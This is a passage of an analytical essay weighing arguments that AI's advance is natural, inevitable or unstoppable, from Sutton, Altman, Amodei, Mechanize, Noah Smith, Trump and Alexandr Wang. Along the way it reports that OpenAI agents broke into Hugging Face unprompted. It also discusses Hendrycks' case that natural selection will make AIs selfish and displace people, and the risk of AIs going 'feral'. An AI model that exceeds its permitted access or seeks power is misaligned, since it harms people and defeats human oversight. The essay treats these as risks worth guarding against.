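Nothing in the first five steps supports the last three. A doctor can use equally good reasoning to predict that a patient will die without showing that the death is welcome. Sutton evidently sees this, since he gives separate reasons for approval.

Sutton's sixth step is a reason to value research, but it doesn't show that the things researchers build should replace people. We could understand the mind very well and decide not to give machines power. The seventh step comes closest to the natural-is-good reading. But Sutton calls AI a new stage because people *design* it, whereas living things only make copies of themselves. That would make AI the least natural thing so far in Mill's second sense. He must mean that AI is natural as part of a cosmic sequence, but being later in a sequence doesn't make something better,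 since the stars burning out would be a later stage too.

Patel raised a similar objection, that Nazis were human too. If we learned that future generations would be Nazis, we wouldn't be happy to hand them power just because they were our descendants. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". He may be right about influence, but that is a weak reason to give up the little we have. His low opinion of the present is a judgement about what we stand to lose and has no bearing on whether AI's advance is natural. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was change too, and that he would want to know what kind of change someone proposed before supporting it.

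Near the end, Sutton says that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, since it would then happen even to people who object. Perhaps he means only that people should be able to choose how they take part. But if he means that they should be able to refuse succession, he has given them a reason to slow AI until they have had a chance to decide.

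### Altman's and Amodei's essays

Sutton states his approval openly. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the heads of the two leading AI companies convey a similar message less directly. He finds four techniques in both Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, two essays from autumn 2024. Both men distance themselves from prophecy and then prophesy. They mention risks without letting these affect their conclusions, and they make their companies seem indispensable without discussing them as businesses. They also present the decisions of particular companies and investors as the next stage in a story of human progress, which Barkett calls teleological naturalization. He concludes that opposing AI then looks old-fashioned in Altman's essay and close to a moral error in Amodei's.

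In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) credits technology with taking people from the Stone Age to farming and then to industry, and he describes a path from there to the Intelligence Age. Barkett observes that a path suggests the destination already existed. Altman also credits the invention to "humanity", although most people had no part in it.

But Barkett leaves out words that point the other way. He emphasizes Altman's three-word explanation of how we got here, "deep learning worked", which he thinks makes AI sound like gravity. Altman's next sentence expands this to fifteen words, ending with "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Dedicating resources is a decision, even if Altman doesn't say who made it. Barkett also quotes the passage about turning melted sand into thinking machines without its opening, in which Altman calls it "one narrow way to look at human history". Altman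 also describes the path to the Intelligence Age as "paved with compute, energy, and human will".

Altman's recommendation doesn't fit the natural-is-good reading very well either. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) highlights his warning that, without enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, reads the whole essay as a plea for governments to help provide power and other resources. If that reading is right, Altman thinks that what governments do affects the outcome. He says he is confident that superintelligence will arrive, but he wants it because he expects it to bring prosperity.

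Barkett's reading of Amodei is less accurate. He relies on a passage near the end of the essay which says that AI would get us more quickly to where "humanity was already headed". The destination in that passage is the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, which Amodei derives from common intuitions about fairness. He says we are heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is therefore presenting a set of moral ideas as natural. Barkett also says that the essay ends by projecting liberal democracy as eternal. The phrase he has in mind, "eternal 1991", comes in the middle of the discussion of governance, where Amodei says that a difficult strategy "could optimistically lead to" it. Shortly before, Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

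Near the beginning of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he usually talks about risks because the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. Barkett doesn't quote this sentence, though it is the best evidence that Amodei thinks AI is inevitable. Amodei's claim is about competition, since his reason is that powerful market forces drive AI development. Because the risks are not predetermined, he thinks people can do more good by working on them than by advertising the benefits.

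In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei comes closer to the language of nature, calling the present "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Nobody decides to become an adolescent, so the comparison makes AI's arrival seem like something that happens to us. But he adds that it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to handle it, so he isn't expressing approval. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as partly a marketing message, since the precautions he recommends suit Anthropic's business, but doesn't accuse him of insincerity. By the end of 2026, Amodei was proposing speed limits for AI.

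Both 2024 essays, then, predict that AI will come and argue that its benefits would be enormous, but neither bases its case on nature. Critics can dispute the two claims separately. Barkett's method may still explain why readers feel the matter is settled, but he acknowledges that analysing a text can't show how readers respond to it.

### Natural selection as a warning

The futurist might prefer to rely on evolution, as people have done almost since Darwin. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". They explain that such early predictions often assumed that natural selection drives life towards greater perfection, so machines had to be the next stage. Biologists no longer believe this. Selection favours whatever reproduces best in its surroundings, which is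 why tapeworms have lost the guts their ancestors had.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gives a more rigorous version of the idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there will be many of them, some will do better than others, and people will keep and copy features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, he expects advanced AIs to become selfish and to displace people.

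Hendrycks takes this as a warning and recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He and the futurist can agree that AI is the next step in evolution and still disagree about whether to welcome it, so the futurist's approval must rest on more than the evolutionary premise.

Boudry and Friederich doubt the premise. They point out that Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and that processes meeting them can vary in how closely they resemble the evolution of wild animals. They describe several ways AI development differs from that evolution. Developers copy ideas from competitors, whereas most animals inherit traits only from their parents. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, while evolution mostly works through small changes. Most importantly, the people doing the selecting can think ahead. Boudry and Friederich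 therefore compare AI development to domestication. Farmers have bred animals for docility for thousands of years, and an AI company might likewise keep the models that do what customers want.

This is a good reply to the claim that selection *must* make AI selfish, but breeders don't always get what they want. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to produce models that would break into Hugging Face, but its agents did so in July 2026. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside a separate argument, that AIs can be expected to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs were to "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Whether AI development resembles wild evolution or domestication therefore depends partly on how well people control it, and they can hardly decide how much control to exercise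 by appealing to evolution.

### What unplanned processes know

A better version of the futurist's view is that we should be reluctant to interfere with AI's advance because unplanned processes often contain knowledge that no planner has. This version doesn't treat nature as an authority. Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No official could collect everything those manufacturers know about their own factories. Similarly, an official deciding which uses of AI to allow can't know what every nurse, farmer and programmer might discover by trying it.

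Hayek's argument is a strong one against central control over how people use AI, but a much weaker one against limits on the largest training runs, because a handful of companies plan those runs years in advance. Amodei mentions the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's suggestion that large companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If so, Hayek's argument may become less relevant as companies grow and acquire better AI.

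Prices also leave out harm to people outside the transaction. If an unsafe model injures someone who never bought it, the company's customers have no reason to pay less. And an unplanned process relies on people to recover from mistakes and learn from them. This works well for restaurants, since a bad one closes and other owners learn from it, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

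The argument can also count against rapid change. In parts of South America, people who eat bitter cassava remove its cyanide through a long series of steps, and many of them couldn't explain what every step is for. Customs like this hold knowledge that no planner put there. The ways people now teach children, check each other's work and decide whom to trust may hold such knowledge too. Someone who respects unplanned knowledge therefore has a reason to worry about a technology that could replace many of these customs within a few years.

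### How often past alarms were false

A related argument is that people have resisted many technologies that turned out well. Victorian campaigners, for example, fought compulsory smallpox vaccination. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators among the advances that regulation or misplaced fear held back. He also observes that most people eventually adopt new technology when they can choose for themselves, and that the technologies people have held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be those that societies decide on collectively.

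We shouldn't trust a list of false alarms too much, since it is easy to leave out the justified ones. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly ten thousand children, very few of them American. Successful alarms are also easy to forget because the harm never happens. A fair count would choose resisted technologies without regard to how they turned out, then record how much was lost when the resisters were wrong and how much was saved when they were right.

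The proportion of false alarms would not settle the question even if we knew it. Suppose that an alarm is justified with probability *q*. Delaying a dangerous technology saves *H*, after subtracting whatever the delay costs, and delaying a harmless one loses *C*. Delay is then worthwhile on average when

> *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If four alarms in five are false, *q* is 0.2, and delay is worthwhile when *H* is more than four times *C*. If 19 in 20 are false, *H* has to be more than 19 times *C*. People fit smoke detectors for much the same reason, even though most of the alarms are false. The record of past resistance is therefore a reason to demand better evidence of danger before slowing a technology, but whether to slow it also depends on how bad the danger is.

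Both arguments deserve a serious answer, but neither belongs to the natural-is-good reading. Hayek's is about who has the relevant knowledge, and the other is about how often fears come true. Someone who relied on them would change her mind if planners turned out to know enough or if this particular alarm proved justified. She would also accept the free brake, since by definition it loses nothing. The futurist would still refuse it, so he needs some other reason for refusing.

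### Liking what we expect

People may also come to approve of AI simply because they expect it. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this general idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people who supported neither party, and gave different groups different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they opposed the candidate. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern. In a second study, students rated a possible change in tuition fees as more desirable the more likely it seemed, but only when they had enough at stake.

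The ratings from people without a party suggest that participants with a party were making themselves feel better about something they cared about. If a candidate is likely to win, many people must like him, which is some evidence that he is good. But this evidence should have influenced people without a party at least as much, since they had less reason to have made up their minds.

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of real events, one of them preregistered (she recorded her plan in advance). They covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. Laurin could not randomly assign people to live before or after a change, but it is hard to explain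 all three results by what people learned in a few days. Her studies extend the 2002 findings rather than directly replicate them, because she compared an expected event with an actual one.

Another experiment suggests that certainty matters a great deal. In 2012, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons reported that people who read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities viewed it more favourably if they were told it would definitely happen. Those told there was a small chance it wouldn't happen viewed it less favourably than people who were told neither. If the same is true of AI, calling its advance inevitable might make people view it more favourably, while calling it very likely might have the opposite effect.

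None of these experiments was about AI, so we don't know whether the effect extends to it. Surveys give some reason for doubt. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, a period when they repeatedly heard that it was coming. But other events may have raised concern in those years, so the trend doesn't show that claims of inevitability had no effect. A proper test would randomly give people either a certain or a doubtful forecast of the same AI system, then ask how much they wanted it. It would also need to describe the benefits identically to everyone, because a confident forecast may make the technology sound more impressive.

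If the effect does occur with AI, some people's approval is poor evidence that AI is good, because they would have come to approve of many other things they expected. The effect wouldn't show that AI is bad, and it might also make critics favor a pause more as a pause came to seem certain.

### Without the appeal to nature

A denaturalization argument traces AI's advance to choices that people could have made differently. It works well against the claim that AI is natural because nobody is responsible for it. Barkett recommends a similar remedy, in which public forums identify the points where AI development could take another direction and treat them as choices. But the people in such a forum would still have to decide whether to slow AI, because knowing that it is possible wouldn't settle that question.

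Critics sometimes make the futurist's mistake in reverse and object to AI because it is artificial. Hume's and Mill's arguments apply to them too. Anaesthetics and poison gas are both artificial, and we judge each by what it does to people.

The futurist can also defend his conclusion without appealing to nature. He might say that greater intelligence is valuable in itself, whoever has it, and that we should want more of it even if machines replace us. We can test this moral claim with an imagined case. Suppose that machines far cleverer than people spread across the galaxy and solve every problem in mathematics, but none of them feels anything or cares about the answers. If the futurist thinks they would be a poor replacement for humanity, he values something besides intelligence, and he should want to know whether the machines will have it before he agrees to let them take over.

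## Four published claims worked through

The engineer, the minister and the futurist each relied on one reading. People who publish claims about AI often use more than one, and a reply can go wrong by answering the most noticeable one. The four claims here come from the founders of a startup, an economist, a president and the head of a laboratory.

### Mechanize: "The future of AI is already written"

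In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain why their startup, which aims to automate the whole economy, would build AI agents that replace workers and not just tools that help them. They argue that the choice between the two is a false one, because somebody will inevitably create the agents. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can only delay.

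> Machines that can do virtually every human job (O) will exist eventually (T), whatever anyone does (A), under any policy, including a ban (R).

The founders claim that stopping automation for good is impossible, but they concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. They also treat the timing of automation as changeable, since they end with an advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable".

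A separate part of the essay argues that full automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance, longer lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. This is a prohibitive-cost argument, since people who delay automation would go without these benefits during the delay. The founders also compare technology with evolution, which produced similar eyes in vertebrates and in squid and their relatives. They use the comparison only to argue that different routes often lead to the same design, and they never say that automation is good because it is natural.

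The two arguments are compatible, because one is about preventing automation and the other is about delaying it. The founders' only slip is near the beginning, where they say the only real choice is to hasten automation or to wait for others to start it. This leaves out the option of persuading the others to wait too.

**The fixed path.** The first argument relies heavily on simultaneous discovery. In 1886, for example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. If so, the date depended on the supply of chips, which governments can restrict.

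Their other main evidence is that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed irrigation, taxation and professional armies without any contact with Europe. This is good evidence that people facing similar problems often find similar solutions, but not that they find them at similar times. Smiths in the Near East were making iron tools by about 1000 BC, and the Aztecs had still not smelted iron 2,500 years later.

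Differences between early societies also count against the founders' claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. People in Mesopotamia smelted copper long before they had writing, whereas the Maya had cities and writing centuries before they had metal. The founders could correctly reply that ores and animals differed from place to place, but that would mean the order depends on conditions, which include laws.

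The founders treat past restraint more carefully than most people who make this kind of claim. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas as alternatives, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. This is a fair way to narrow it, because they give a reason for each exception.

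Their supporting cases are less convincing. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption. All three efforts failed, but in each case only some states imposed the restriction, whereas the founders' claim is about restraint by everyone.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the result is mixed. Nobody has rid the world of them, which supports the view that somebody will build a sufficiently powerful technology. But nearly all states have none, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Refusing AI might be harder than refusing the bomb, since a bomb doesn't make a country richer.

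The founders also argue that robots are more efficient, since a worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand at once. That shows which method would win in an open market, but legislators can decide how open the market is. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Because every airline has to follow the rule, none loses customers to competitors by obeying it. We don't know how long such a rule would survive if machines became much better than pilots.

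**Replies to the fixed path.** Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and answers the claim about order by arguing that people can achieve differential development, which means advancing some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit objects that the founders ignore the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. He grants that it isn't very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on purpose could choose its own route. This is the right kind of objection to an impossibility claim because it names a condition that could change, but it too relies on a trend that might not continue. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

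**The case for speed.** The founders say that the benefits of automating all jobs will probably far exceed the costs, and conclude that we should accelerate. But if automation is coming anyway, as the essay first argues, we will get most of those benefits whatever we do, and hurrying would only bring them earlier. If automation could arrive in 2040 or 2050, the founders should compare ten extra years of benefits with the harm people could prevent by using those years to prepare. The essay doesn't make this comparison.

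Their best answer is that ten years is a long time for people who are ill. If AI cures would prevent a third of deaths, delaying them by ten years would lead to about 200 million preventable deaths. To defend the claim that AI's path is fixed, they can say that a ban would have to last forever while the rewards for breaking it kept growing.

The undated claim is probably true, provided that research continues. The stronger claim, that our choices make little difference to the order and manner in which technologies arrive, is poorly supported. We can be fairly confident that this essay doesn't establish the case for acceleration, though that case might be right.

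### Noah Smith: from "possible" to "going to happen"

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith published *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on Noahpinion. The essay also circulated under a less cautious title, "Godlike AI Is Coming, Whether We Pace The Frontier Or Not". An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI gets better at improving AI, and so improves ever faster until it far surpasses people. Smith thinks that if one is possible, "it's going to happen". He says that if governments and companies halved the rate of progress, it might come in 2037 instead of 2032, or in 2030 instead of 2028.

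> If an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen (O) within a few years of when it would have happened anyway (T), whatever governments and AI companies do together (A), unless they halt progress completely (R).

Smith thinks we could slow AI down "if we got sufficiently scared", so he is not using the impossibility reading about slowing. He objects that slowing achieves too little, which is a weak form of the prohibitive-cost reading. He also doesn't believe we could engineer a complete halt, citing competition. That claim is mostly a prediction of what people will do.

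In this claim, "possible" has to mean more than consistent with the laws of physics. An intelligence explosion might meet that standard and still never happen, because it might need a thousand times more computing power than anyone can pay for. Smith summarises the evidence on both sides. Ramez Naam, in a guest post for the blog, argued that each advance in AI research needs exponentially more resources, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, the evaluation organisation METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

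Smith's step works only if "possible" means that AI will reach the threshold for an explosion on its current path if nobody stops it. With this meaning, the conclusion follows easily, but the premise is much harder to establish.

An event that has some chance of happening each year may still never happen if that chance shrinks quickly enough, so the step can't be defended by saying that anything with a chance of happening must happen in the end. If there is a 10 per cent chance every year that somebody starts an intelligence explosion, it is almost certain to happen eventually. But if the chance is 10 per cent in the first year and then halves every year, because governments get better at inspecting data centres, the total chance over all future years is only about 19 per cent.

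**How much a slowdown buys.** Smith treats slowing and halting as quite different, but the difference is one of degree. If the threshold is *D* years away at the present pace, and we reduce the pace to a fraction *f*, it takes *D*/*f* years to get there. The delay is therefore

> *D*/*f* − *D*

Halving the pace doubles the wait. This gives Smith's figures if the slowdown starts about five years before 2032, or two years before 2028. An even slower pace gives a much longer delay.

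| Pace of progress | Delay if the threshold is 2 years away | Delay if it is 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 years | 5 years |
| A quarter | 6 years | 15 years |
| A tenth | 18 years | 45 years |

These figures assume that progress is steady up to the threshold and that the slowdown lasts until then. Keeping AI at a tenth of its pace for fifty years would be extremely hard, especially as training got cheaper. The limit on training runs in the earlier calculation delayed a capability by roughly one to seven years if everyone obeyed it. Smith is therefore probably right that realistic policies would delay AI by only a few years, but the reason is that strict limits are hard to maintain.

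**Vinge's argument against a halt.** Smith's claim that nobody could stop AI completely relies on Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it. Vinge's reason was that a country which passes laws against such machines merely ensures that "someone else" gets them first. This reason works best against one government acting alone, but Vinge started with all governments acting together. If they are all afraid and all act, it isn't clear who the someone else is. It could be a government that cheats, which is a serious possibility, or a private group that manages to hide a very large data centre.

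**What a few years are worth.** Smith calls a delay of two to five years "small potatoes". On the earlier assumption about cures, a five-year delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points. Smith's own view of the danger makes that reduction seem achievable. In August, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his blog, he wrote that AI had a substantial chance of killing most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He added that slowing AI might give people time to improve security around biological laboratories. They could do that work whether or not an intelligence explosion was near.

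The usual argument for delay is that it gives researchers time to make AI safe. Smith replies that an intelligence explosion would overtake their work, because the superintelligent AI would do the remaining research itself. He may be right about the later stages, but people would build and test the system that starts the explosion, and extra years could help them choose a more trustworthy one.

He also argues that steady progress will produce godlike AI within our lifetimes even without an explosion. That weakens his case against pacing, because he accepts that pacing might work if progress is steady. If he doesn't know whether to expect steady progress or an explosion, he has a reason to keep pacing available as an option. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend something like this. They want the United States to prepare now for a slowdown it might need later,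 using policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

Smith's best answer is that a world frightened enough to hold AI to a tenth of its pace would have almost halted it, and that he never expected people to go that far. This is reasonable as a forecast, but we can be fairly confident that the step from "possible" to "going to happen" fails unless "possible" already includes most of the conclusion. His estimate of a few years is probably about right for the policies now under discussion, but his view that a few years hardly matter is the weakest part of the essay.

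### President Trump: "not going to be putting on brakes"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he replied that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, he posted that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

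His refusals became firmer later in the month. On 26 September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he promised never to stifle AI, adding, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

> The US government will not limit the pace of AI development (O) while Trump is president (T), because limits would help China.

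This sentence has no place for A. Trump heads the government he is talking about, so he is announcing a decision.

Trump almost certainly didn't mean "We can't stifle it" as a claim of impossibility, though it is the only one of these remarks that sounds like one. He had just promised never to stifle it, and people don't usually promise not to do things they are unable to do. He probably meant "can't" in the sense of "mustn't", as in "we can't be late". On 14 September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, he had warned people not to "kill the Golden Goose", a warning that makes sense only if they could kill it.

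Trump refuses to slow AI development because he thinks doing so would lose America its lead and achieve very little, since he doesn't believe the danger is real. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots will not take over the world. Together, these reasons make a prohibitive-cost argument, in which slowing down would bring a large loss and almost no benefit.

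The first reason would be a better reply to someone who wanted America to slow down alone. Amodei's plan was joint, and The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) points out that it targets the two biggest obstacles, competition between companies and competition between countries.

Trump could reasonably doubt that China would take part. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* cites a CNN journalist, John Liu, who said that China had given no sign of matching an American slowdown. But at the White House on 24 September, President Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump wrote that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both accounts of China's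 position could be accurate, since a government can want human control over AI without wanting to develop it more slowly.

The minister would slow down if her rivals did, but Trump's remarks in September suggest that he would not. He said that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology up to others, and Mint quotes him as asking, about cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" In the two-party game, slowing down together is worth 4 to each state. A leader who expects to win the race may value racing at more than 4, and would then refuse to sign an agreement, however good the inspections were.

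Critics therefore need to question how much he expects to gain by winning. They could argue that a state might win the race and then lose control of its own AI, or that a country with a large lead could slow down for a few months and still be ahead. The second argument relies on his own boast that America is ahead "by a lot", although he might answer that the lead is large because nobody slowed down.

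By November, he seemed to have accepted part of the first argument. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. They may not affect the pace of development at all. On the same occasion, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, so he evidently thinks his government can direct the industry.

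Trump's best answer to the charge of recklessness is that he never rejected all controls. On the day he promised not to stifle AI, he and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews, as Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. He could also say that Beijing's promises are hard to check.

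We can be highly confident that Trump's statements were a refusal, which he defended mainly by warning about losing ground to China. We can be much less confident about what his government will do for the rest of his term, because within eight weeks he went from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to promising joint guardrails.

### Alexandr Wang: "Superintelligence is arriving"

Alexandr Wang runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory. His 22 November 2026 post on X begins "Superintelligence is arriving" and then says that people's actions over the next year will greatly affect the future. Later he criticises what he calls lazy thinking in the AI industry, which The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* summarises as the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against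 Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wants the whole industry to leave what he calls the "default path".

> If AI companies continue on the default path, AI will soon (T) surpass people in nearly every field (O). If the whole industry (A) acts differently, people can avoid handing society over to it.

The opening is a forecast, although it sounds like an inevitability claim. We say that a train is arriving even when a signalman could still stop it. In a second post the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever. He therefore rejects the impossibility reading. He doesn't rely on the other two readings either, since he neither says that changing course would mean giving up too much nor suggests that it would be wrong.

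He is less clear about what he thinks people can avoid. He might mean superintelligence itself, its arrival within a few years, or only the handover of society to it. He is firmest about the handover, which he says we should not accept. This would make his post more a call to direct AI than to slow it. His employer had taken a similar position a year earlier. In a letter reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "in sight" but that it was an open question what people would direct it towards.

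Wang's main evidence for the forecast comes from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The *Free Press Journal* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks, and cites *Scientific American* as saying that independent mathematicians think it is almost certainly valid. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang reasons that very few jobs demand as much intelligence as problems like this. He concludes that AI now has the intelligence to surpass people but still lacks specialist knowledge, practical connections to the world and experiments.

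If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof in hours, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow and drug companies for patients to recover. Wang treats experimentation as a minor remaining gap, but in many fields it may take most of the time. His forecast could be right about software and AI research, where tests are quick, but several years too early for medicine.

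**What leaving the default path would involve.** Wang already accepts that the future is open, so the useful reply is to ask what he would do differently. In a response quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the general argument but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

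Wang came closest to a plan in his second post. He said Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for research. Cutting the research share to a tenth would reduce its research chips from 50,000 to 10,000. But if its total number of chips doubled every year, it would be back to 50,000 research chips in about 2.3 years. A limit on the share would slow research for a while, but a lasting slowdown would need a limit on the number of chips. Outsiders would also need some way to check what the chips were doing.

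Wang's best answer is that one company can't change the industry's path, which is why he addressed everyone. He can also point out that Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months. Both points are fair, although a company can delay a launch and keep training. Even if he thinks joint action is necessary, he could say what Meta would do provided its rivals agreed to do the same.

Wang's position is consistent, and he almost certainly wasn't claiming that nobody can change the course of AI. His forecast is plausible for fields where machines can check their own work, and more doubtful elsewhere. He hasn't described the alternative in enough detail for anyone to judge whether it would work.

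### The four results

| Claim | Reading | Reply that fits | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | Impossibility, about stopping for good; prohibitive cost, about delay | Ask for evidence about joint restraint, and compare early automation with late | Probably true if undated; the case for acceleration is incomplete | Moderate on the first point, fairly high on the second |
| Smith | Prohibitive cost: slowing achieves too little, and nobody will agree to halt | Ask what "possible" means, and what people could do with the extra years | The step to "going to happen" fails; the estimate of a few years is reasonable | Fairly high on the first point, moderate on the second |
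| Trump | A refusal, defended by the cost of losing ground to China | Question what winning would be worth, and offer an agreement that both sides can check | Not an impossibility claim, and a poor guide to later policy | High on the first point, moderate on the second |
| Wang | None of the three: a forecast with a call to change course | Ask what Meta and its rivals would do differently | Consistent, but too vague to test | High |

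For each claim there is also a reply that comes easily to mind and misses.

| Claim | Tempting reply | Why it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | "We stopped human cloning, so we can stop this." | The founders limit their claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages, and cloning doesn't |
| Smith | "OpenAI paused its training twice, so AI can be slowed." | Smith agrees that we could slow AI, and doubts that it would help much |
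| Trump | "Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before." | He says that his government has the power to restrain AI, and he declines to use it |
| Wang | "He says it is arriving, so he contradicts himself when he says it isn't inevitable." | He is forecasting what will happen if companies continue as they are, and asking them not to |
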